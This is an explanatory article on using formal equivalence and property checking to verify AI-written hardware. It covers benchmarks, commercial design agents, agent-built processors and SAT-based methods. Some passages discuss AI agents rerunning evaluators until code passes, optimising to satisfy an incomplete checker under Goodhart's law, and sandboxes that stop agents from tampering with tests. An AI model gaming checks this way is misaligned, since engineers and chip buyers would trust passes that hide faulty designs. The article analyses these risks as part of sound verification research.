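# Formal equivalence and property checking of AI-generated hardware designs

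## How a chip is designed and where AI output can be checked

Formal equivalence checking and formal property verification are two ways to prove mathematically that a digital circuit does what its designers intended. An equivalence checker takes two descriptions of a circuit and either proves that they give the same outputs for every permitted input or produces an input on which they differ. A property checker takes one description and a rule, such as "this buffer never overflows", and either proves that the circuit obeys the rule in every state it can reach or produces a sequence of inputs that breaks it. Chip companies have used commercial tools of both kinds since the 1990s, on circuits written by people and on circuits generated by other software. AI systems now also write hardware code, from single blocks to whole processors. Neither kind of proof depends on who or what wrote the circuit,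 so engineers can use the same tools on AI output. It is still unclear how much assurance a passed check gives when nobody has a reason to trust the circuit's author.

### From specification to silicon

A block that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, begins as a few sentences in a specification: the block receives the numbers a and b and, one clock cycle later, delivers their sum and a carry bit. The specification usually sets targets for speed, power and area too. It may also define the output while the chip is resetting, or its writers may have overlooked this.

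An engineer or an AI model then writes the block as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or its successor SystemVerilog. RTL code describes a circuit as registers plus the logic that computes their next values. The main line of the adder's code sets the output register to a + b at each tick of the clock. Engineers check RTL by simulating it on chosen inputs and by proving assertions, which are rules about its signals over time. If they have a reference model, meaning an older design or a C++ program that they already trust, they can compare the new code with it. Without a reference model, this step is the weakest point in the flow, because no prover accepts an English sentence as input.

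Next, a synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. The tool can choose among different circuits for the same function. For example, the simplest 64-bit adder passes a carry from each bit position to the next, which is slow, while faster adders compute the carries in a branching tree but use more gates. An equivalence checker compares the netlist with the RTL to catch errors introduced in this step, but it cannot catch a mistake that was already in the RTL. If the RTL subtracts where it should add, a netlist that also subtracts will pass.

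Physical design tools then place the gates on the chip's surface, build the network that distributes the clock, and route the wires. They may resize gates or insert new ones, so engineers repeat the equivalence check afterwards. Engineers also run other checks, which *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists as timing analysis, design-rule checking, layout-versus-schematic comparison, and analysis of power and signal integrity. For the adder, timing analysis checks whether the slowest carry arrives before the next clock tick, and layout-versus-schematic comparison checks whether the drawn shapes form the circuit in the netlist. The full set of checks that a design must pass before manufacture is called signoff.

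Finally, the factory makes the chip, and engineers test the physical device for function, speed and power. A fault that first appears at this stage can force a respin, in which the factory makes the chip again with corrected masks (the stencils that print the circuit). A failure at any earlier stage also sends the team back, but it costs less to fix.

### Trying some inputs or covering all of them

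Engineers still check RTL mostly by simulation. A testbench, which is code wrapped around the design, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. Engineers write some inputs to test particular cases, and a program generates others at random within set limits. Coverage metrics record which parts of the design the tests have exercised. Zheng and colleagues point out that no single metric can show that the testing is complete.

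Simulation cannot feasibly try every input to a 64-bit adder, because two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 possible pairs of values, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10^22 years. Random tests find bugs that affect many inputs but usually miss rare ones. Suppose the adder fails only when a carry that starts in the lowest bit travels all the way to the top. This requires both lowest bits to be 1 and exactly one of the two bits to be 1 in each of the other 63 positions. A random pair meets these conditions with probability 2^-65, so a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss the bug. An engineer who knows how adders fail would catch it with a single test, by adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number. Whether simulation finds such a bug therefore depends heavily on whether someone thought to test the right case.

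A proof gets around the count by using the structure of the circuit. In the simple adder, position i receives the bits aᵢ and bᵢ and an incoming carry cᵢ, and produces a sum bit sᵢ and an outgoing carry cᵢ₊₁. It works correctly if

2cᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

The three incoming bits have only eight combinations, so a tool can check them all. If the equation for position i is multiplied by 2^i and all 64 equations are added, every carry between neighbouring positions appears once on each side and cancels. The sum bits, together with the final carry, therefore equal a + b plus any carry into the lowest position. Checking eight cases at each of the 64 positions, 512 in total, proves this sum correct for all 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of a and b.

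Real tools have to find helpful structure by themselves in circuits much less tidy than this one, and they do not always succeed. Memory makes the task harder, because the tool must consider every state the circuit can reach as well as every input. Matt Graham, who manages verification products at the design-software company Cadence, gave a rule of thumb in SiliconANGLE's *Cadence announces ChipStack ‘Super Agent’ system for chip design and verification* (2026): "Double the gate count, square the state space." Strictly, the rule applies to bits of storage rather than gates. A circuit with n bits of storage has up to 2^n states, and doubling the bits squares that maximum. Zheng and colleagues name this state explosion as the main obstacle to using formal methods on large designs. A formal run can therefore end with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Simulation always returns some result,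 and with special-purpose hardware to speed it up, it can run a complete chip together with its software.

### Accepting output only after an independent check

Some AI safety researchers want to require this kind of check before anyone uses what an AI produces. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They reason that a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find, so even a system whose workings people do not understand "can be required to provide safety proofs" for the actions it recommends.

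*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's output affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must show that each output meets the specification, relative to the model, before the output can affect the world. The scheme does not depend on how the AI was built or trained, so the AI can be entirely opaque.

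The paper grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which is a proof concise enough for a person to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1, randomised tests built from a template are level 3, and formal proof that a failure cannot happen within the model is level 9. The paper recommends level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The random simulation of an adder is near level 3, and an equivalence proof is at level 9.

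Chip design looks like the best existing precedent for such a scheme, for three reasons. First, faults are expensive enough that companies already pay to avoid them. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes 60 to 70 percent of a chip's development cost and schedule, and a 2024 industry survey in which the average project had more than 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 designers. Second, designs have an exact meaning. A netlist is a set of logical functions, whereas checking that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a definition of harm and a model of the people who receive the advice. Third, the tools are decades old and have long been used on output that no person wrote, since synthesis software produces nearly every digital netlist. Dalrymple and colleagues include formally verified replacements for buggy software and hardware among their worked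 examples. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists secure hardware among the areas where it may demonstrate its methods.

One weakness of the precedent is that synthesis tools, although they make mistakes, do not search for outputs that pass the checker without doing what the designer intended. An AI system that rewrites a circuit until every check passes is doing that search, even if nobody meant it to. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measurement that tracks the real goal in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measurement. An incomplete set of assertions that was good enough for a careful human designer may therefore be inadequate for a system that optimises to pass them.

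### Five conditions for relying on the check

A rule of "no pass, no use" protects the buyer of a chip only if all of the following hold.

1. Somebody has written down the intended behaviour, completely and in a form that the tool can read. For the adder this takes a line. For a memory controller it takes hundreds of rules, and engineers can forget some. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification First*, a sponsored post by the verification firm Axiomise, insists that deterministic tools must always validate AI output, yet it concedes that specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous. Axiomise sells formal verification, so the concession carries more weight than the advice.

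2. The tool reaches an answer. If it runs out of time or memory, or covers only the first fifty clock cycles, the team must decide whether to reject a circuit that may well be correct. A team under deadline that waives the result has no gate any more.

3. The tool is itself correct. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to trust only that small program. Commercial equivalence checkers are far larger, and what an engineer normally gets from one is a verdict, with no proof for a second program to recheck.

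4. The behaviour that matters lies inside the model. A logical proof about the adder covers ones and zeros and leaves out delay, heat and voltage. Attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physics of the hardware underneath, as the same paper acknowledges. It cites research on Rowhammer, an attack in which repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in the row next to it.

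5. The factory builds the object that the tool checked. A proof about Tuesday's netlist does not cover an edit made on Thursday, or a circuit that someone adds after signoff.

A failure of any one is enough to let a faulty circuit through or, with the second, to leave the team without a verdict.

### The design agents on sale in 2026

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens are the leading sellers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use for all the steps above. In 2026 all three announced AI agents that carry out long stretches of the work. The agents call the companies' existing tools and act on the results.

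Cadence's ChipStack agent, released in February, reads specifications, writes test plans and testbenches, runs simulations and proposes fixes. SiliconANGLE reported that an engineer stays involved at each stage. By June, Cadence (2026) had announced a "Level-5" version that it said chooses its own next steps while engineers supervise, with early access planned for the second half of the year. The agent still runs Cadence's established Xcelium simulator and Jasper property checker, and a Cadence executive described it as "grounded in our signoff-accurate engines".

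In July, Synopsys (2026) presented an agent that covers functional verification from the test plan to debugging and closing coverage gaps. The company claims it reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster; a footnote describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without the company's agent technology. Customers were still evaluating the agent at the time. In September, Synopsys introduced a broader platform, Autopilot. Downing (2026) reported in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that the platform was due for general availability by the end of the year.

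Siemens made checking the main selling point of its Fuse agents. According to Siemens (2026), the agents continuously validate their decisions against "deterministic, physics-based EDA engines", and the flow they run includes Calibre, the company's existing signoff tool for layouts. Hertz (2026) explains the reasoning in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows*: language models are trained to produce plausible output, with correctness as a by-product, whereas a signoff tool only analyses existing designs and returns the same answer every time.

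Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, says of the three products that the agents "all answer to older tools". That is accurate, but the announcements report gains in speed and coverage, and none gives the number of faults that the agents' checks missed. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, considers Siemens's approach the most credible answer so far to engineers who regard autonomy levels as marketing, but wants audited baselines for the Synopsys figure. His firm, Futurum, discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including some in the article.

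The bigger worry is that the agents also prepare the inputs to the older tools. The Cadence and Synopsys agents write test plans as well as running the tests. If a plan leaves out a case that matters, a simulator will still correctly report that the design passed. Zheng and colleagues warn that, across the whole field, tests, assertions and proofs can satisfy every available tool without capturing what the designer meant.

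Siemens's agents also generate Liberty files, which record the delay, power and noise of every type of logic gate in a library under different conditions. Siemens runs its own circuit simulators in the same loop to verify the files. This check matters because, as Hertz notes, one bad entry can cause a timing analyser to report a design as finished when the manufactured chip will be too slow. Even an analyser that is working correctly can't catch the error, because it has no other record of the gate's delay.

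## Simulation tests and equivalence proofs as judges of AI-written designs

Most benchmarks of AI-written RTL code run each design against a testbench and count it as correct if it passes. A few count it as correct only if an equivalence checker proves that it matches a reference model the AI never sees. Code often passes the first check and fails the second, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which check produced it.

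### The same code under both checks

The widest gap comes from *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,114 tasks built from small chip designs. The designs come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many people's circuits together. In each task, a model must recreate a missing module (a self-contained part of a design) using only the surrounding code.

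Each project came with its own testbench, so the researchers first used those to check the generated code. Code that compiled passed 95 to 97 percent of the time. They then used Yosys, an open-source design tool, to join each generated module and the original in a miter, a circuit that feeds both the same inputs and signals any difference in their outputs. They used a SAT solver, with induction over 30 clock cycles for modules with memory, to try to prove that no difference can occur. The best of 11 open models, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote code that compiled in 86.8 percent of the tasks but was proved equivalent in only 23.4 percent. If its compiled code had passed the testbenches at the usual rate, it would have scored about 83 percent on them.

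The testbenches were weak. The median one reached about 67 percent on a combined measure of code coverage and contained a single assertion, which here means a line of Python that compares an output with an expected value. Such a test can miss a fault by never triggering it, or by triggering it without checking the output that goes wrong. Only about 26 percent of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80 percent coverage. Counting assertions is crude, as Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge, because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of values. But the tests have another weakness, which is that the projects' designers wrote them for whole projects, so they may barely exercise the one module that the model rewrote.

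Better tests narrow the gap between simulation and formal results. For *RealBench*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 60 modules from an open-source processor, an SD card controller and a set of encryption circuits, and hand-wrote testbenches that run every line of the reference code. They also checked each design for equivalence with JasperGold, Cadence's formal tool. GPT-4-Turbo's score for a single attempt fell from 9.4 percent under the tests to 4.4 percent under the equivalence check. DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 8.0 to 7.8 percent, and o1-preview's stayed at 13.3 percent. The same researchers rechecked GPT-4-Turbo's answers to RTLLM, an older and widely used benchmark, and found that 44.2 percent of the designs that passed its tests failed the formal check.

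Tests can run every line of a design and still miss faults. The main line of the adder in the previous section runs on the first addition, so one test gives it full line coverage even if a long carry goes wrong. Jin and colleagues also measured coverage on the reference code, and a faulty design may contain quite different lines.

The smallest gap so far is on CVDP, a benchmark from Nvidia with tasks written by engineers. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 448 AI-written designs that had passed the official CVDP tests. They compared the 216 designs that had a reference against it, and reran the tests with different random inputs. They found that 31 of the 448 designs, or 7 percent, were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because more than half of the designs had no reference. They turned the counterexamples into new tests, which rejected 22 of the 31.

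Researchers can also grade a testbench without any AI output, by planting small faults in a correct design and counting how many the tests catch. *GateTruth* (2026) applied this method, called mutation testing, to public RTL benchmarks, and the tests caught only about 56 percent of the planted faults. Some planted faults may not change the circuit's behaviour, so even a perfect testbench could score below 100 percent. The audit had to leave out CVDP because Nvidia withholds the reference solutions from its public release to keep them out of models' training data. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how good the tests are.

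### Scores by date

Simulation tests are still the usual way to judge AI-written designs. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) evaluates models on four benchmarks under their official rules. Three of the benchmarks (VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP) use testbenches alone, and the fourth, ChipVerilog, adds an equivalence check.

AI agents now get top scores on the test-based benchmarks, mostly by retrying. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that edits its code, runs the benchmark's evaluator and repeats until the code passes. The agent solved 3.2 percent of CVDP's code-completion tasks after the first round and all of them after 82. Models that get a single attempt score much lower, as do the specially trained models in *RTL-Interact* (2026).

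*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest benchmark to rely on equivalence checking. Its first version, from June 2026, has several thousand designs and three tasks. In the first, a model describes a design in its own words and then rebuilds it from that description alone. In the second, it describes a hidden block of code and later fills it back in. In the third, it repairs a real bug from a user's report. Eight models attempted a sample of 420 designs and 108 bug reports, and Cadence's equivalence checkers judged the results.

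| Benchmark | Check | Model and date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | Tests | GPT-5.3 agent, repeated attempts, June 2026 | 100% |
| VerilogEval v2 | Tests | RTL-Interact-32B, one attempt, October 2026 | 77–80% |
| CVDP, 92 agent tasks | Tests | ChipArc with Kimi K3, repeated attempts, November 2026 | 89 of 92 |
| CVDP | Tests | RTL-Interact-32B, one attempt, October 2026 | 48.7% |
| RealBench, modules | Equivalence | o1-preview, one attempt, July 2025 | 13.3% |
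| NotSoTiny | Equivalence | Qwen3-Coder 480B, December 2025 | 23.4% |
| RTL-BenchLS, rebuild from a description | Equivalence | Claude Sonnet 4.5, June 2026 | 23.1% |
| RTL-BenchLS, fill in a block | Equivalence | Llama 3.3, June 2026 | 28.2% |
| RTL-BenchLS, repair a bug | Equivalence | DeepSeek-V3.2, June 2026 | 12.0% |

The difference between the upper and lower rows is not due to the judge alone. The equivalence scores also come from older models, which had no chance to correct their work, and from harder designs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.1 percent on VerilogEval's original tasks. It scored 62.2 percent when it had to rebuild VerilogEval's designs from its own descriptions, and 23.1 percent when it did the same for RTL-BenchLS. The second drop is much larger and reflects the change in designs. The form of the description also matters. When the model could describe a design as a Python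 program instead of in plain English, its score on RTL-BenchLS rose to 52.1 percent.

One failure on the second task was the kind of error that tests tend to miss. The hidden block computed the overflow flag of an 8-bit circuit that could add and subtract. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the textbook formula for signed overflow, which is right for addition but wrong for subtraction. A testbench that only added numbers would not have caught the error.

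The choice of judge may also shape the models. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on VerilogEval and on VeriThoughts, a benchmark that uses equivalence checking. Models that learned from testbench results improved more steadily with size on VerilogEval, while those that learned from formally verified examples ranked near the top of the open models on VeriThoughts. The researchers suspect that some models fit one benchmark's design too closely. An agent that reruns the evaluator until it passes has an even more direct incentive to fit that evaluator. In the ChipArc paper, Wang and colleagues quote the designers of the GPT-5.3 agent, who concede that a pass may mean only that the code "satisfies the visible harness".

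### Correct designs that fail the proof

An equivalence checker compares a design with one particular circuit, but a specification often allows several. Suppose the task for the adder doesn't specify the output during reset. If the reference outputs zero and the model's version holds the previous sum, the checker will reject a design that breaks no stated rule. It will also reject a design that gives the right answer one clock cycle later than the reference, even if the task doesn't specify the delay.

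This objection applies most to NotSoTiny, where the model gets no specification and has to infer what the missing module did. It applies less to RealBench, where the specifications average almost 200 lines per module. Jin and colleagues rewrote them by hand until another engineer could build the circuit from the text alone. For a later version of RTL-BenchLS, with more than 17,000 cases, AI agents and then people checked that each module's specification points to a single behaviour. That version also includes repairs that tidy up the code without changing what it does. For these repairs, Wang and colleagues accept that requiring a match with the developer's own fix may reject valid alternatives, so they added a language model with a checklist as a second judge.

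Tests can also reject good designs. One clock generator in the *GateTruth* audit failed its own testbench 20 times because the test read the clock at the instant the design changed it. Verilog does not define which happens first, so another simulator might have reported no failures.

The checker can also fail to reach an answer. Before settling on their tasks, Ghorab and colleagues ran their script on each reference design paired with a copy of itself. Every design is equivalent to itself, yet the script failed on 1,948 of the 3,062 candidates, and the researchers dropped them. They were right to do so, but it means the tool failed on nearly two-thirds of the original tasks before any AI was involved. The 1,114 that remain may be simpler than the rest. Identical copies are also the easiest pair to prove equal, so the script could still fail on a correct design that arranges its registers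 differently. The 23.4 percent is therefore best read as the share of designs that the tool proved equal, and the share that are correct may be larger.

In *GRADE-RTL* (2026), which compares AI-written code with ten open-source designs, a design fails if the checker finds a difference, stops with an error or runs out of time. This rule is right for keeping bad designs out, but a model's score under it reflects the tool's limits as well as the model's mistakes.

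Some researchers also object that a yes-or-no verdict discards information. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (2026) proposes deriving properties from the reference and counting how many the new design satisfies. Ghorab and colleagues compute the share of the logic that matches the reference, which averaged 66.8 percent for Qwen3-Coder. Such scores are useful for comparing models but not for accepting a design, because a circuit that is two-thirds right still doesn't work.

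When a good reference exists, engineers can use equivalence proofs to guide the AI as well as to grade its designs. Zheng and colleagues describe systems, including FormalRTL, that return each counterexample to the model so it can revise its code. But many new designs have no reference.

### Agreement between models in place of a reference

In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one. They reasoned that if several separately trained AI models write circuits that behave identically, the circuits are probably correct. Their method has five steps.

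1. Four models from different developers (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder) each write five designs from the same specification, which gives up to 20 candidates.
2. JasperGold compares the candidates in pairs. Each comparison ends in a proof of equivalence, a difference or an inconclusive result.
3. The method groups designs only on the strength of a proof. If A equals B and B equals C, all three belong together. An inconclusive result never joins two designs.
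4. It picks the largest group and counts how many of the four models contributed to it.
5. If the count reaches a chosen threshold, the method accepts the group's design. Otherwise it leaves the task to the ordinary checks.

The team tried this on 78 CVDP tasks and could evaluate 70 of them. They used CVDP's official tests to judge correctness only after the method had made its choice. All four models agreed on 19 tasks, or 27 percent, and 18 of those 19 designs were correct. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 75 to 99 percent. With a threshold of three models, the method accepted 23 designs, of which 20 were correct. Always taking the largest group, however small, gave 44 correct designs out of 70.

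The formal comparison helped. Earlier methods simulate designs with a testbench that a language model wrote, then group the designs that behave alike. When Alvanaki and colleagues grouped the same candidates this way, four-way agreement was right 84 percent of the time with testbenches from Gemini or GPT, but only 43 percent with testbenches from Claude. In one task, a data encoder, Claude's tests grouped four faulty designs with sixteen correct ones because no test input revealed the difference.

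Language models gave worse results when asked to judge the designs directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29 percent of the wrong designs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 3 percent of them, but it also rejected 86 percent of the correct ones. These results are a reason for caution about any benchmark that uses a language model for part of its judging, although newer models may do better.

Still, the proof shows only that the designs match each other, not that they do what the customer wanted. If a sentence in the specification is easy to misread, all four models may misread it in the same way. In one of the 19 cases, the four models produced circuits with provably identical behaviour that failed the tests. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public code, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

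The figure of 18 out of 19 also depends on tests. The ChipArc audit found that at least 7 percent of its designs that passed CVDP's tests were wrong. If the same share applied here, about one of the 18 would be wrong. Agreement among the models is also partly a sign that the task was easy. On the 51 tasks where the four models did not all agree, the largest group was still right 26 times, so the method holds back about as many good designs as bad ones. Alvanaki and colleagues present the method as a way to sort candidates before verification, and the evidence supports only that use.

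### How engineers checked the processors that agents built

Benchmarks mostly cover single modules. In 2026 two groups reported that AI agents had designed or redesigned whole processors, and both groups' evidence of correctness came from running programs.

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word list of requirements for VerCore, a simple processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. In twelve hours the agent produced several versions, each with a finished layout. The fastest had an estimated clock speed of 1.48 GHz in a 7-nanometre process. The agent reviewed its own plans in writing, then built a testbench for each module and fixed the module until it passed. Finally, it ran test programs on the whole processor and checked that every register write and memory access matched those of Spike, an existing, human-written software simulator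 of RISC-V.

This comparison caught real bugs. In one run, Spike's record showed a write to register 2, but VerCore wrote to register 5. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. After a jump, the processor should discard the instructions it has already fetched from the old path, but VerCore executed one of them. Spike is a strong reference because the agent did not write it. However, the comparison covers only the programs the agent chose to run, the last of which was CoreMark, a standard speed benchmark. The report describes no formal proof.

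Two months later, the same team published Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, with four more designs. Again the checks were simulations, mostly against trusted software:

- For an encryption circuit, the agent used official test cases and about 100,000 random inputs, and compared the outputs with a standard Python library.
- For a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit floating-point numbers, it ran 918,000 cases. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19.
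- For a new function in a network switch, it sent about 23,000 packets through the design, using tests that it had written for the purpose.
- For VerTQ, an accelerator for language models that took 80 hours, it compared each module with a Python version and then simulated all 36 layers of a small language model. The team had too few servers to test more than 64 tokens of context, while real uses may need tens of thousands.

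VerTQ also shows how hard it is to check a design against a reference that it should match only approximately. The accelerator rounds numbers differently from the Python version to save hardware, so small differences are normal. The agent had to investigate each difference and decide whether it was harmless. Most were, but one came from a faulty formula for exponentials, which the agent replaced. In a case like this, the test gives no clear pass or fail, and the agent that wrote the circuit also decides which errors matter.

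In *From Seed to BLOOM*, a team in Berkeley (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol redesign BOOM, a RISC-V processor that researchers had improved by hand for more than a decade. The agents worked for just under a month. Each new version had to pass a set of short instruction tests and run 128 excerpts from SPEC CPU2017, a standard collection of demanding programs, in a sandbox that the agents could neither see inside nor change. The best version, BLOOM, then ran the full programs, more than 30 trillion instructions in all, on a hardware-accelerated simulator and finished them 2.34 times faster than BOOM.

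The speed figure is based on a 130-nanometre manufacturing process with public specifications, which the agents could use to tune their design. In a commercial 16-nanometre process, whose details the team could not show to the agents, BLOOM's slowest signal path was about 14 percent longer than BOOM's. BLOOM would then have to run at a lower clock rate than BOOM, which would reduce the overall gain to roughly 1.6 times.

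Running the full SPEC programs, which total 30 trillion instructions, is an impressive test of correctness. It exposed a few complex bugs that the faster checks had missed, and the agents needed human guidance to fix them. The excerpts used during development contain fewer than 4 billion instructions. A different set of programs might expose more bugs, because some of the agents' changes affect behaviour that SPEC hardly tests. For example, the agents relaxed the handling of the fence instruction, which keeps memory accesses in order so that other cores and devices see them correctly. Programs that run mostly on a single core barely test whether that ordering still holds.

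The sandbox prevents an agent from raising its score by tampering with the test, but it doesn't make the test more complete. Cui and colleagues could not simply have run an equivalence check between BLOOM and BOOM, because a faster processor is supposed to produce its results in different clock cycles. A proof would have to show that BLOOM obeys the RISC-V instruction set definition, and they report no such proof.

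A smaller project, ChipArc, did use a formal tool. The team let its agents optimise an accelerator for the arithmetic behind RSA encryption, and accepted a change only if the design still passed simulation and a bounded proof. The agents cut the circuit's area by 68 percent and its energy use by 83 percent, compared with a first version that an AI had also written. The formal check exposed a bug in how the circuit exchanges signals with its surroundings, which the functional tests and a further set of 24 tests had missed. A bounded proof covers only a limited number of clock cycles, so it can't rule out a fault that takes longer to appear.

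## Proving that two circuits without memory are equivalent

Equivalence is easiest to prove for combinational circuits, which have no memory, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Most industrial checks reduce to this case, because engineers can usually cut a circuit at its registers and compare the logic between them.

### The miter as a formula

In the adder from the first section, each position should pass on a carry of 1 if at least two of its three input bits (a, b and the incoming carry c) are 1. One circuit for this, writing ab for "a AND b", is

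f = ab OR bc OR ca

Another uses a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and which the adder needs anyway for its sum bit:

g = ab OR c(a XOR b)

To compare two circuits, the checker builds a miter, which connects their outputs f and g to an XOR gate. The gate's output d is 1 exactly when f and g differ. If each circuit has several outputs, the checker pairs those with the same name, gives each pair an XOR gate and ORs the results to produce d. The circuits are equivalent if no input makes d equal 1.

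A SAT solver can answer this once the checker has translated the miter into clauses. A clause is a list of variables, some of them negated, of which at least one must be true. The gate p = ab becomes three clauses:

- NOT p OR a
- NOT p OR b
- p OR NOT a OR NOT b

The first two clauses rule out p = 1 when either input is 0, and the third rules out p = 0 when both inputs are 1. Together they allow only the values that a working AND gate can produce. The whole miter needs 30 such clauses and 12 variables, one for each input and each gate output. The checker then adds a last clause, d, which requires the two circuits' outputs to differ.

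If the solver finds values that satisfy all 31 clauses, the values of a, b and c are a counterexample. If it reports "unsatisfiable", no input can make d equal 1. Every input produces wire values that satisfy the 30 gate clauses, so the clause that fails must be the one requiring d to equal 1. The same argument works for a miter with 128 inputs.

The formula for f and g is unsatisfiable. When a and b are equal, both circuits output a, and when they differ, both output c. Now suppose an AI model writes the second circuit with one gate inverted:

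h = ab OR c NOT(a XOR b)

The solver can refute this with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. Two of the three inputs are 1, so the carry should be 1, but h is 0.

### Decision diagrams and the order of the variables

Earlier checkers relied on binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one input variable at a time and end at 0 or 1. If every path tests the variables in the same order, and the program merges identical parts and removes redundant tests, each function has exactly one diagram. The checker can then build a diagram for each circuit and compare them. Both f and g give the same four-test diagram when the order is a, b, c. The diagram for the faulty h also has four tests, but those tests lead to different places.

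The size of a diagram can depend enormously on the order. For the final carry of a 64-bit adder with inputs a and b, 191 tests are enough if the diagram tests the lowest bits of both numbers, then the next bits, and so on upwards, because it only has to track the current carry. If it tests all of a before any of b, it needs at least 2^64 - 1 tests, about 1.8 × 10^19, because it has to distinguish every value of a, each of which leaves a different condition on b.

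Müller, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models*, point out that finding the best order is NP-complete and that building a diagram can take exponential time even if the finished one is small. For some functions, including multiplication, every order is bad. Jiang and Villa (2009), in *Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification*, describe how improved SAT solvers replaced decision diagrams, which were too unreliable.

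### Merging equal points inside the circuits

A SAT solver alone often fails on large miters too. Brand (1993), at IBM, extended the range of equivalence checking by dividing the problem into smaller ones. Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification*, and later Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2006), in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, developed the approach into roughly the form that tools use today, which engineers call SAT sweeping:

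1. Simulate the miter on random inputs and group the wires that had the same value every time.
2. Starting near the inputs, take two wires from a group and ask the solver whether they can ever differ.
3. If they cannot, merge them into one wire. If they can, simulate the counterexample, which may also split other groups.
4. Continue towards the outputs, trying the whole miter from time to time in case it has become easy.

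Suppose one 64-bit adder computes its carries with f and another with g. Each carry in one adder matches the corresponding carry in the other throughout the simulation, so the checker puts those two carries in the same group. The solver proves the lowest pair equal, and the checker merges them. Both adders then have the same incoming carry at the next position, so the solver's next problem also has only three inputs. The solver handles dozens of these small problems instead of one with 128 inputs.

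Random simulation also suggests some false pairs because it misses rare cases. A fast adder may contain a wire that is 1 only if all 64 positions would pass a carry along, so the wire looks like a constant 0 in simulation. The solver finds an input that makes it 1 and the checker drops the pair, so a false pair wastes time but cannot cause a wrong merge.

Some merges need no solver. Both f and g contain the gate ab, and a checker that looks up each new gate in a table builds it only once. Kuehlmann and colleagues report that 30 to 50 percent of the gates in netlists freshly generated from industrial RTL are redundant, so simplifications like this remove many gates with little computation.

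In the carry example, besides ab, f contains bc OR ca, while g contains c(a XOR b). These differ when all three inputs are 1, but the outputs still agree because ab is then 1, which makes both outputs 1. Two equivalent circuits can therefore have few equal internal points, and the solver has to resolve the rest by search. This search is trivial for three inputs, but it may never finish for two large circuits built on different principles.

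### How far the method reaches

Deciding whether two combinational circuits are equivalent is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, every correct method takes more than polynomial time on some circuits. Practical cases are easier because one circuit is usually derived from the other. A synthesis tool changes a design through many local steps, and most of the original's internal signals remain in the result.

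Mishchenko and colleagues measured the benefit on 18 miters of 33,000 to 223,000 AND gates. A plain SAT solver failed to finish 14 of them within half an hour. Their tool, which combined merging with quick simplification of the circuit, solved all 18 in 11 to 93 seconds each. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because the researchers had sized each miter so that the tool would take about a minute. On a second set of 16 industrial miters, the tool solved all 16 and the plain solver solved only six, but the plain solver was faster on five of those six, which is a good reason for step 4 above.

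In 2006, researchers insisted that equivalence checking was not a "solved problem". *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) calls it settled as an engineering task for combinational circuits, which have no memory. Recent results mostly support that for circuits that resemble each other. In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) took 665 circuits from two verification competitions and compared each with an optimised version of itself. ABC, an open-source tool that uses SAT sweeping, proved 655 pairs equivalent within 5,000 seconds per pair. A SAT solver with its merging techniques switched off proved 628.

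They also compared each circuit with an identical copy. ABC proved all 665 pairs, since it can merge identical gates as it reads them. The solver without merging failed on 40 of them, so a search that ignores structure can fail to prove even that a circuit is equivalent to its own copy.

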